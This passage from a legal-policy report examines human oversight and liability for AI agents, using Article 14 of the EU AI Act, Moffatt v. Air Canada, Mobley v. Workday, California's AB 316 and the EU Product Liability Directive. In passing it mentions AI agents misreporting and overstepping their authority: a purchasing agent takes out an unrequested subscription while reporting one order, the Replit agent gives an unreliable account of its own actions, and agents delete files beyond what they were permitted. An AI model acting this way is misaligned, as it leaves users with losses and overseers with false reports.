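The two approaches can be combined. The recruitment software company could meet Article 14 by requiring human approval at the points IMDA recommends, and the employer could use the audits IMDA recommends to check that the recruiter's oversight works. A customer can also make parts of the framework enforceable against the supplier by writing them into a contract, though this is easier for a large employer than for the small firm with an office agent. IMDA advises organisations that can't get enough information or control from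 a supplier to look for an alternative or give the agent less to do. For the small firm, keeping the agent away from CVs may be the only affordable option.

### Does requiring oversight make matters worse?

In an influential 2022 critique, the researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. Worse, the policies can legitimise systems that officials should not use. An agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, then blame that person when the decision is wrong.

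This matches the danger of the moral crumple zone, but Green also argues that even if nobody blames the overseer unfairly, her presence may lead the public to accept a system that would otherwise look too risky. An employer could reassure candidates that "a recruiter reviews every application" even though the recruiter spends only five seconds on each.

The Act doesn't use oversight as a substitute for a good system, which answers the charge that oversight excuses every other fault. Article 14 is particularly concerned with risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. A software company can't lawfully sell a badly tested recruitment agent just because a person can stop it. But it doesn't follow that overseers can deal with the remaining risks, which are likely to be the ones that engineers found hardest to remove.

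The Act also addresses automation bias, but requires only that the system enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. Awareness may not help much, since Dissanayake and colleagues warned participants about the limits of the supplied checks and most of the silent defects still got through.

Oversight sometimes works, so policy should require the conditions that make it work. Sterz and colleagues set out such conditions, and the fruit fly researchers met most of them because they had time, expertise, full records and the authority to reject a result. A person can also consider reasons that nobody built into the system, such as a candidate's explanation for a gap in her career. If the recruiter's role were abolished, nobody would be there to consider such reasons, and the employer might still use the agent.

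Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public should then be able to review and approve that justification before the agency adopts the system. This would shift the burden from the individual overseer to the institution. Baum and colleagues partly do the same by moving oversight to the stage before the agent acts, but their approach starts after someone has decided to use an agent. Green's proposal is more demanding because agencies would have to justify that decision too.

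Public approval suits a welfare agency better than a private employer. The closest equivalent in the Act is an assessment of a system's effects on fundamental rights before it is used. EdLaw's *Obligations of providers and deployers* describes this as a duty of deployers governed by public law, so a private company that screens applicants would not normally have to do one.

But Green's demand for evidence could apply to any employer. Before letting the agent send rejections, the employer could test whether its recruiters find planted mistakes at the speed they would work. If the recruiters miss most of the mistakes, the employer should give them more time or restrict the agent to drafting. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively". It doesn't explicitly require such a test, but a regulator could reasonably ask an employer or its supplier how they know the oversight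 is effective.

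## Liability law: who pays when an agent causes harm

A regulator can fine an employer whose recruiter never really oversaw its hiring agent, but the rejected candidates get none of the money. To recover their losses, they need liability law, which determines who must compensate whom. Two of the most discussed cases involve software simpler than an agent: a chatbot that misinformed an airline passenger, and tools that help employers screen job applicants.

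### An airline and its chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the site's chatbot, a passenger who had already travelled could still get the reduced bereavement fare by applying within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The same answer linked to a page that said the fare could not be claimed after travel. Moffatt bought tickets for both directions and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused the discount.

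In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. The tribunal accepted all of this and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages. (Two slips in the tribunal's addition left Moffatt $20 short.)

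Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The case became well known for that argument, although the wording was Rivers's and not the airline's. He called it a remarkable submission and replied that the chatbot was just part of the website. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, so Moffatt, the affected party, had no duty to oversee the chatbot.

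The decision carries little weight as precedent. Business Law Today notes that it didn't come from a court. In a message to other lawyers titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem superficially. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and there was no oral hearing. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a post on Barry Sookman's blog, describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

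The finding of carelessness rests on especially little evidence. Air Canada provided no information about how its chatbot worked, so the tribunal knew little more than that the chatbot and the web page disagreed. A better-prepared company might have shown that it tested the chatbot and corrected errors quickly. The tribunal also had no reason to consider whether the chatbot's builder should pay, because Moffatt had sued only the airline.

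### Suing the builder as the employer's agent

Derek Mobley sued Workday, which builds software for screening job applicants, but none of the employers that used it. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and was rejected every time. He says he sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later.

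In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Workday objected that the federal laws against discrimination cover employers, and it was only a software vendor. But these laws define "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the case to proceed on that basis. Judge Rita Lin reasoned that a company can be an agent if employers delegate to it a function they traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants. "Agent" here has its legal meaning of someone who acts on another's behalf and subject to their control, and it refers to Workday the company rather than its software.

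Before ruling, Lin asked the parties who would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold software that rejected everyone from historically Black colleges, according to Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*. An employer that didn't know about the filter would have no discriminatory intent, so if the law didn't cover the vendor, there might be nobody liable for intentional discrimination. This would be a responsibility gap caused by the statute's wording rather than by an unpredictable machine.

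Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate impact claims proceed, which concern practices that disproportionately harm a protected group regardless of intent. The Trump administration has told federal agencies to give disparate impact claims low priority, so much of their enforcement now depends on private lawsuits like this one.

One difficulty with the theory is that a legal agent is subject to its principal's control, but employers can't inspect Workday's scoring rules. The legal scholar Chang (2026) replies in *Algorithm as Agent* that the right to control is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it. An employer can switch off a feature, audit the results, override a rejection or end the contract. This is a good legal answer, but it shows how little control the law may require. An employer that could only cancel its contract might have enough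 control to make Workday its agent but far too little to catch a wrongful rejection.

### Where the case stands

No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. The rulings so far are about which claims can proceed and who can join them. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants with age discrimination claims to join together, and more than 15,000 have. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* reports that on 22 June 2026 she let claims under California law go ahead because Workday allegedly designs and operates its tools there. In July she refused Workday an immediate appeal on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

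The plaintiffs asked in September to represent much larger classes of applicants. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, they argue that the tools apply common screening logic across employers, so a court can decide once whether that logic discriminates. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked Lin to break up the age group. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

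Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments. Workday says that each customer chooses and configures the features, and that the customer's recruiters decide whom to reject. It says the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that hadn't. It also argues that for most of the 15,000 applicants, there is no evidence that its AI scored them.

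The comparison between employers is weaker than it seems, because most job applications end in rejection or silence anyway. Only a difference in rates between similar applicants would reveal much. The lack of evidence is a more serious problem for the plaintiffs, but it arises partly because applicants don't hold the records and can't see whether software produced a score. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi* reports that experts think there have been few such lawsuits because many applicants don't know employers use AI.

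Workday also cites the employers' recruiters in its defence, which is close to what Green warned about. A spokesperson told ITPro for *‘The claims in the suit are false’* that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring process" and that its tools have "human oversight at their core". This is a fair defence if recruiters really judge the applications, but if they just follow the ranking, the software is in practice making the decision.

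### California removes one excuse

Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, enacted by AB 316, has applied since January 2026. If someone sues over harm that AI allegedly caused, a defendant who developed, modified or used the AI can't use the defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule therefore covers those who build, deploy or direct an agent. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), calls it a "simple but powerful guardrail".

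Baker Botts, a law firm, describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted", which seems accurate. The statute creates no new right to compensation, so a plaintiff still has to prove negligence or some other claim. The defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or present evidence that another person or organisation was at fault.

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI in California over the July attack, OpenAI couldn't defend itself by arguing that its agents had chosen the target themselves. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack. That would let it make much of the forbidden argument anyway, because people often call a system autonomous when they can't predict what it will do. The statute should make more difference when a court divides the blame. Software presumably isn't a "person or entity", so a defendant can't assign part of the fault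 to the agent and leave the victim without that share of the damages.

### Europe treats software as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on product liability makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they were careful. It covers stand-alone software, software that customers use over the internet, and AI systems, according to Pliauskaite's *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (2024). DataGuidance's *EU* reports that the directive's introduction treats AI developers as manufacturers.

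The claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts also consider its foreseeable uses and the effects of any ability to keep learning after it goes on sale. An agent that permanently deletes family photos when its user has permitted it to remove only temporary files would probably count as defective.

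Proving this from outside would be hard, so the Directive helps the claimant in two ways. Once the claimant has made the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must also presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage.
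- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

If the technology is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. The presumptions would help someone in Davidov's position, who knows the photos disappeared but can't reconstruct why the script chose that folder.

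The Directive protects only natural persons, and only against death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of data that isn't used professionally. It would not cover Lemkin's business database, Moffatt's purely financial loss on overpriced tickets, or the discrimination that Mobley alleges. It doesn't normally apply to a firm that merely uses an agent, but a firm that substantially modifies the product can become liable as a manufacturer.

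The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline for member states to write them into national law. Claimants generally can't enforce a directive directly against a company, so people in a country that misses the deadline may have to wait for the new protections. The Directive also allows a defence that scientific knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence matters for agents, and national laws may differ on it because countries can restrict it.

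### What the law of agency can and can't do

A different approach starts from the rules for people who act on behalf of others. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform. The user doesn't specify which platforms or methods are acceptable, when the agent should ask for consent, or whether it can pass work to other agents. People who hire brokers and lawyers have faced such questions for centuries. Kolt groups these into problems of information, authority, loyalty and delegation.

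All four can arise in the toner purchase. The agent reported a single order, which left the manager without information she needed, and it isn't clear that her permission to spend €80 authorized it to take out a subscription. If the builder earned a commission from the shop, the subscription might have served the builder's interests instead of hers. And if the agent had passed the payment to a second agent, someone would have to decide whether she had allowed that. A human purchasing agent would owe her duties on each of these points.

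Agency law also protects outsiders. If a firm gives a shop good reason to believe that a representative has authority, the representative's orders can bind the firm even if it privately forbade them. If the same rule applied to software, it would be fair to hold the firm to the first subscription. The second is less clear, because the shop could see two identical orders within a minute.

Getting an AI agent to behave like a dutiful human agent is difficult. Kolt argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. A commission motivates a human broker because she wants the money, whereas an AI agent's behaviour depends largely on training that its user doesn't control. A client can question a broker about a strange trade, but the Replit agent's answers show how unreliable an AI agent's own account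 may be. A broker who breaches her duties can also lose her savings and licence, which an AI agent doesn't have.

Builders and deployers respond to the threat of paying damages, so the duties can still have force if the law enforces them against people and companies. But the agency analogy doesn't determine which of them should pay. Treating the software as the user's representative suggests that the user should, just as Air Canada was held responsible for its chatbot. Chang instead treats the vendor as the employer's agent, which makes the builder liable in its own right.

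### One loss of $100,000

Suppose the office manager's agent, while tidying the shared folder, deletes the only copy of a client's technical drawings, and the client pays $100,000 to have them redone. The builder designed the agent so that deletions skip the Trash, the firm had no backup, and the manager approved a prompt that didn't mention the drawings.

Under negligence law, the client must prove that someone failed to take reasonable care. If a court blames the builder for 60% of the loss and the firm for 40%, they pay in those proportions. As the manager's employer, the firm would normally pay for her mistakes. If the client can't prove that either the builder or the firm was careless, the client bears the whole loss. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but legislators or courts still have to decide who is strictly liable.

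An indemnity is a promise in a contract to cover someone else's losses. It doesn't bind the client, who never signed the contract, but it changes how much each of the companies that signed ultimately pays. If the firm accepted terms that require it to indemnify the builder, it has to reimburse the builder's share.

| Rule | Builder pays | Firm pays | Client bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, with fault split 60/40 | $60,000 | $40,000 | $0 |
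| Negligence, with no carelessness proved | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Strict liability for the builder's defective product | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Strict liability for the deployer | $0 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Negligence, split 60/40, and the firm indemnifies the builder | $0 | $100,000 | $0 |

The last row applies only if the firm has enough money to pay both the client and the builder. If it has only $70,000, it pays the client $40,000 and the builder $30,000, and the builder bears the other $30,000. An indemnity from a small customer may therefore be worth little to the builder, even if paying it bankrupts the customer.

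### The cheapest preventer

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to prevent it. To apply this to the drawings, suppose the builder has 5,000 similar customers, each with a one in 1,000 chance of such a loss in a year. The expected loss is $100 per customer per year. The figures below are also invented, except for the manager's success rate, which matches the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught early in a session.

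| Precaution | Cost per customer in the first year | Share of losses prevented | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder sends deletions to the Trash, for $50,000 in total | $10 | 90% | $90 |
| Firm keeps its own backup | $60 | 95% | $95 |
| Manager spends 20 hours reading scripts | $800 | 17% | $17 |

The builder can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. A backup would also be worth its cost if the builder did nothing, so a court could reasonably find both the builder and the firm careless. But once the builder has fixed the deletions, a $60 backup would save only another $9.50. In practice, a firm should have a backup anyway, because disks fail and people delete things too. Reading every script costs more than it saves under all of these assumptions, which is a good reason not to make the manager pay.

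If the law put the whole loss on the firms, they might all buy backups for $300,000 a year to avoid a problem that the builder could mostly fix for $50,000. They could in theory demand the fix from the builder instead, but a small firm accepts standard terms and may not know that deletions skip the Trash until it loses something.

Who can most easily prevent the harm depends on the kind of mistake. If the agent deletes old drafts that a client needs for a lawsuit, it is the firm that deployed it, because the builder can't know the client needs them, while the firm could make the subfolder read-only in a few minutes. A rule that always makes the builder pay, or always the deployer, will sometimes charge a company that could have done very little to prevent the harm.

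### Should the deployer, the builder or both pay?

The best argument for making deployers liable is that they choose the task and the permissions, and the victim usually knows who they are. Moffatt dealt with Air Canada and had no reason to know who had built its chatbot. Suing the builder is easier when one product may have affected people at hundreds of companies. If Mobley could sue only the employers, he would have to bring dozens of cases without knowing which of them had switched on which features.

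A company's ability to bear liability depends on its size as much as its role. In the example, a builder with 5,000 customers can expect about five losses a year, so it can add $100 to each customer's price and pay the claims. A small firm would probably never have such a loss, but one could ruin it if it were uninsured. A startup builder with 50 customers is in a similar position, since it would expect one loss every 20 years. Strict liability for builders could therefore favour large AI companies over new competitors. The EU Directive makes a small concession by letting a small company that makes a software component agree with the manufacturer using it that the manufacturer won't seek reimbursement. An injured person can still sue either of them.

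Making both companies liable seems best in most cases. The victim could recover the full loss from either one, and the two could then divide it according to what each could have prevented. The Directive takes this approach when several companies are liable under it. Joint liability also protects the victim if one company has no money.

It has drawbacks, though. The companies may spend a lot arguing about the split, and Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* predicts that rulings like those in *Mobley* will raise the risk of indemnity disputes between vendors and employers. Large builders could also use indemnities to make small customers pay for the builders' own design faults. Courts or legislators would need to limit such clauses, at least in standard terms that the customer can't negotiate.

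### Liability and the missing log

Liability can also make companies less willing to keep the records that oversight needs. Suppose 100 customers each claim $100,000 from a builder, and its logs would show that it was at fault in 70 cases and not in the other 30. Without the logs, only 20 customers could prove their case. The builder would pay $7 million in damages if it kept the logs and $2 million if it deleted them. If courts presumed fault whenever logs were missing, it would pay $10 million after deleting them, so it would do better to keep them.

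The EU Directive moves in this direction, since a manufacturer that withholds evidence faces a presumption that its product is defective. But the manufacturer only has to disclose evidence it has, so the duty may not apply to a company that never recorded anything. Separate logging duties, like those in the AI Act for high-risk systems, are needed to cover such companies. A presumption could also unfairly penalize small deployers for missing logs that only the builder could have kept, so it should apply to whichever company controlled the logging.

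Test results raise a similar problem. In May 2026 a magistrate judge in *Mobley* refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data because Workday's lawyers had curated the data and used the results, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. One argument for this protection is that companies might test less if every bad result could be used against them. But Workday tells the public that it tests its products "rigorously", and the applicants can't check that claim against the withheld data.
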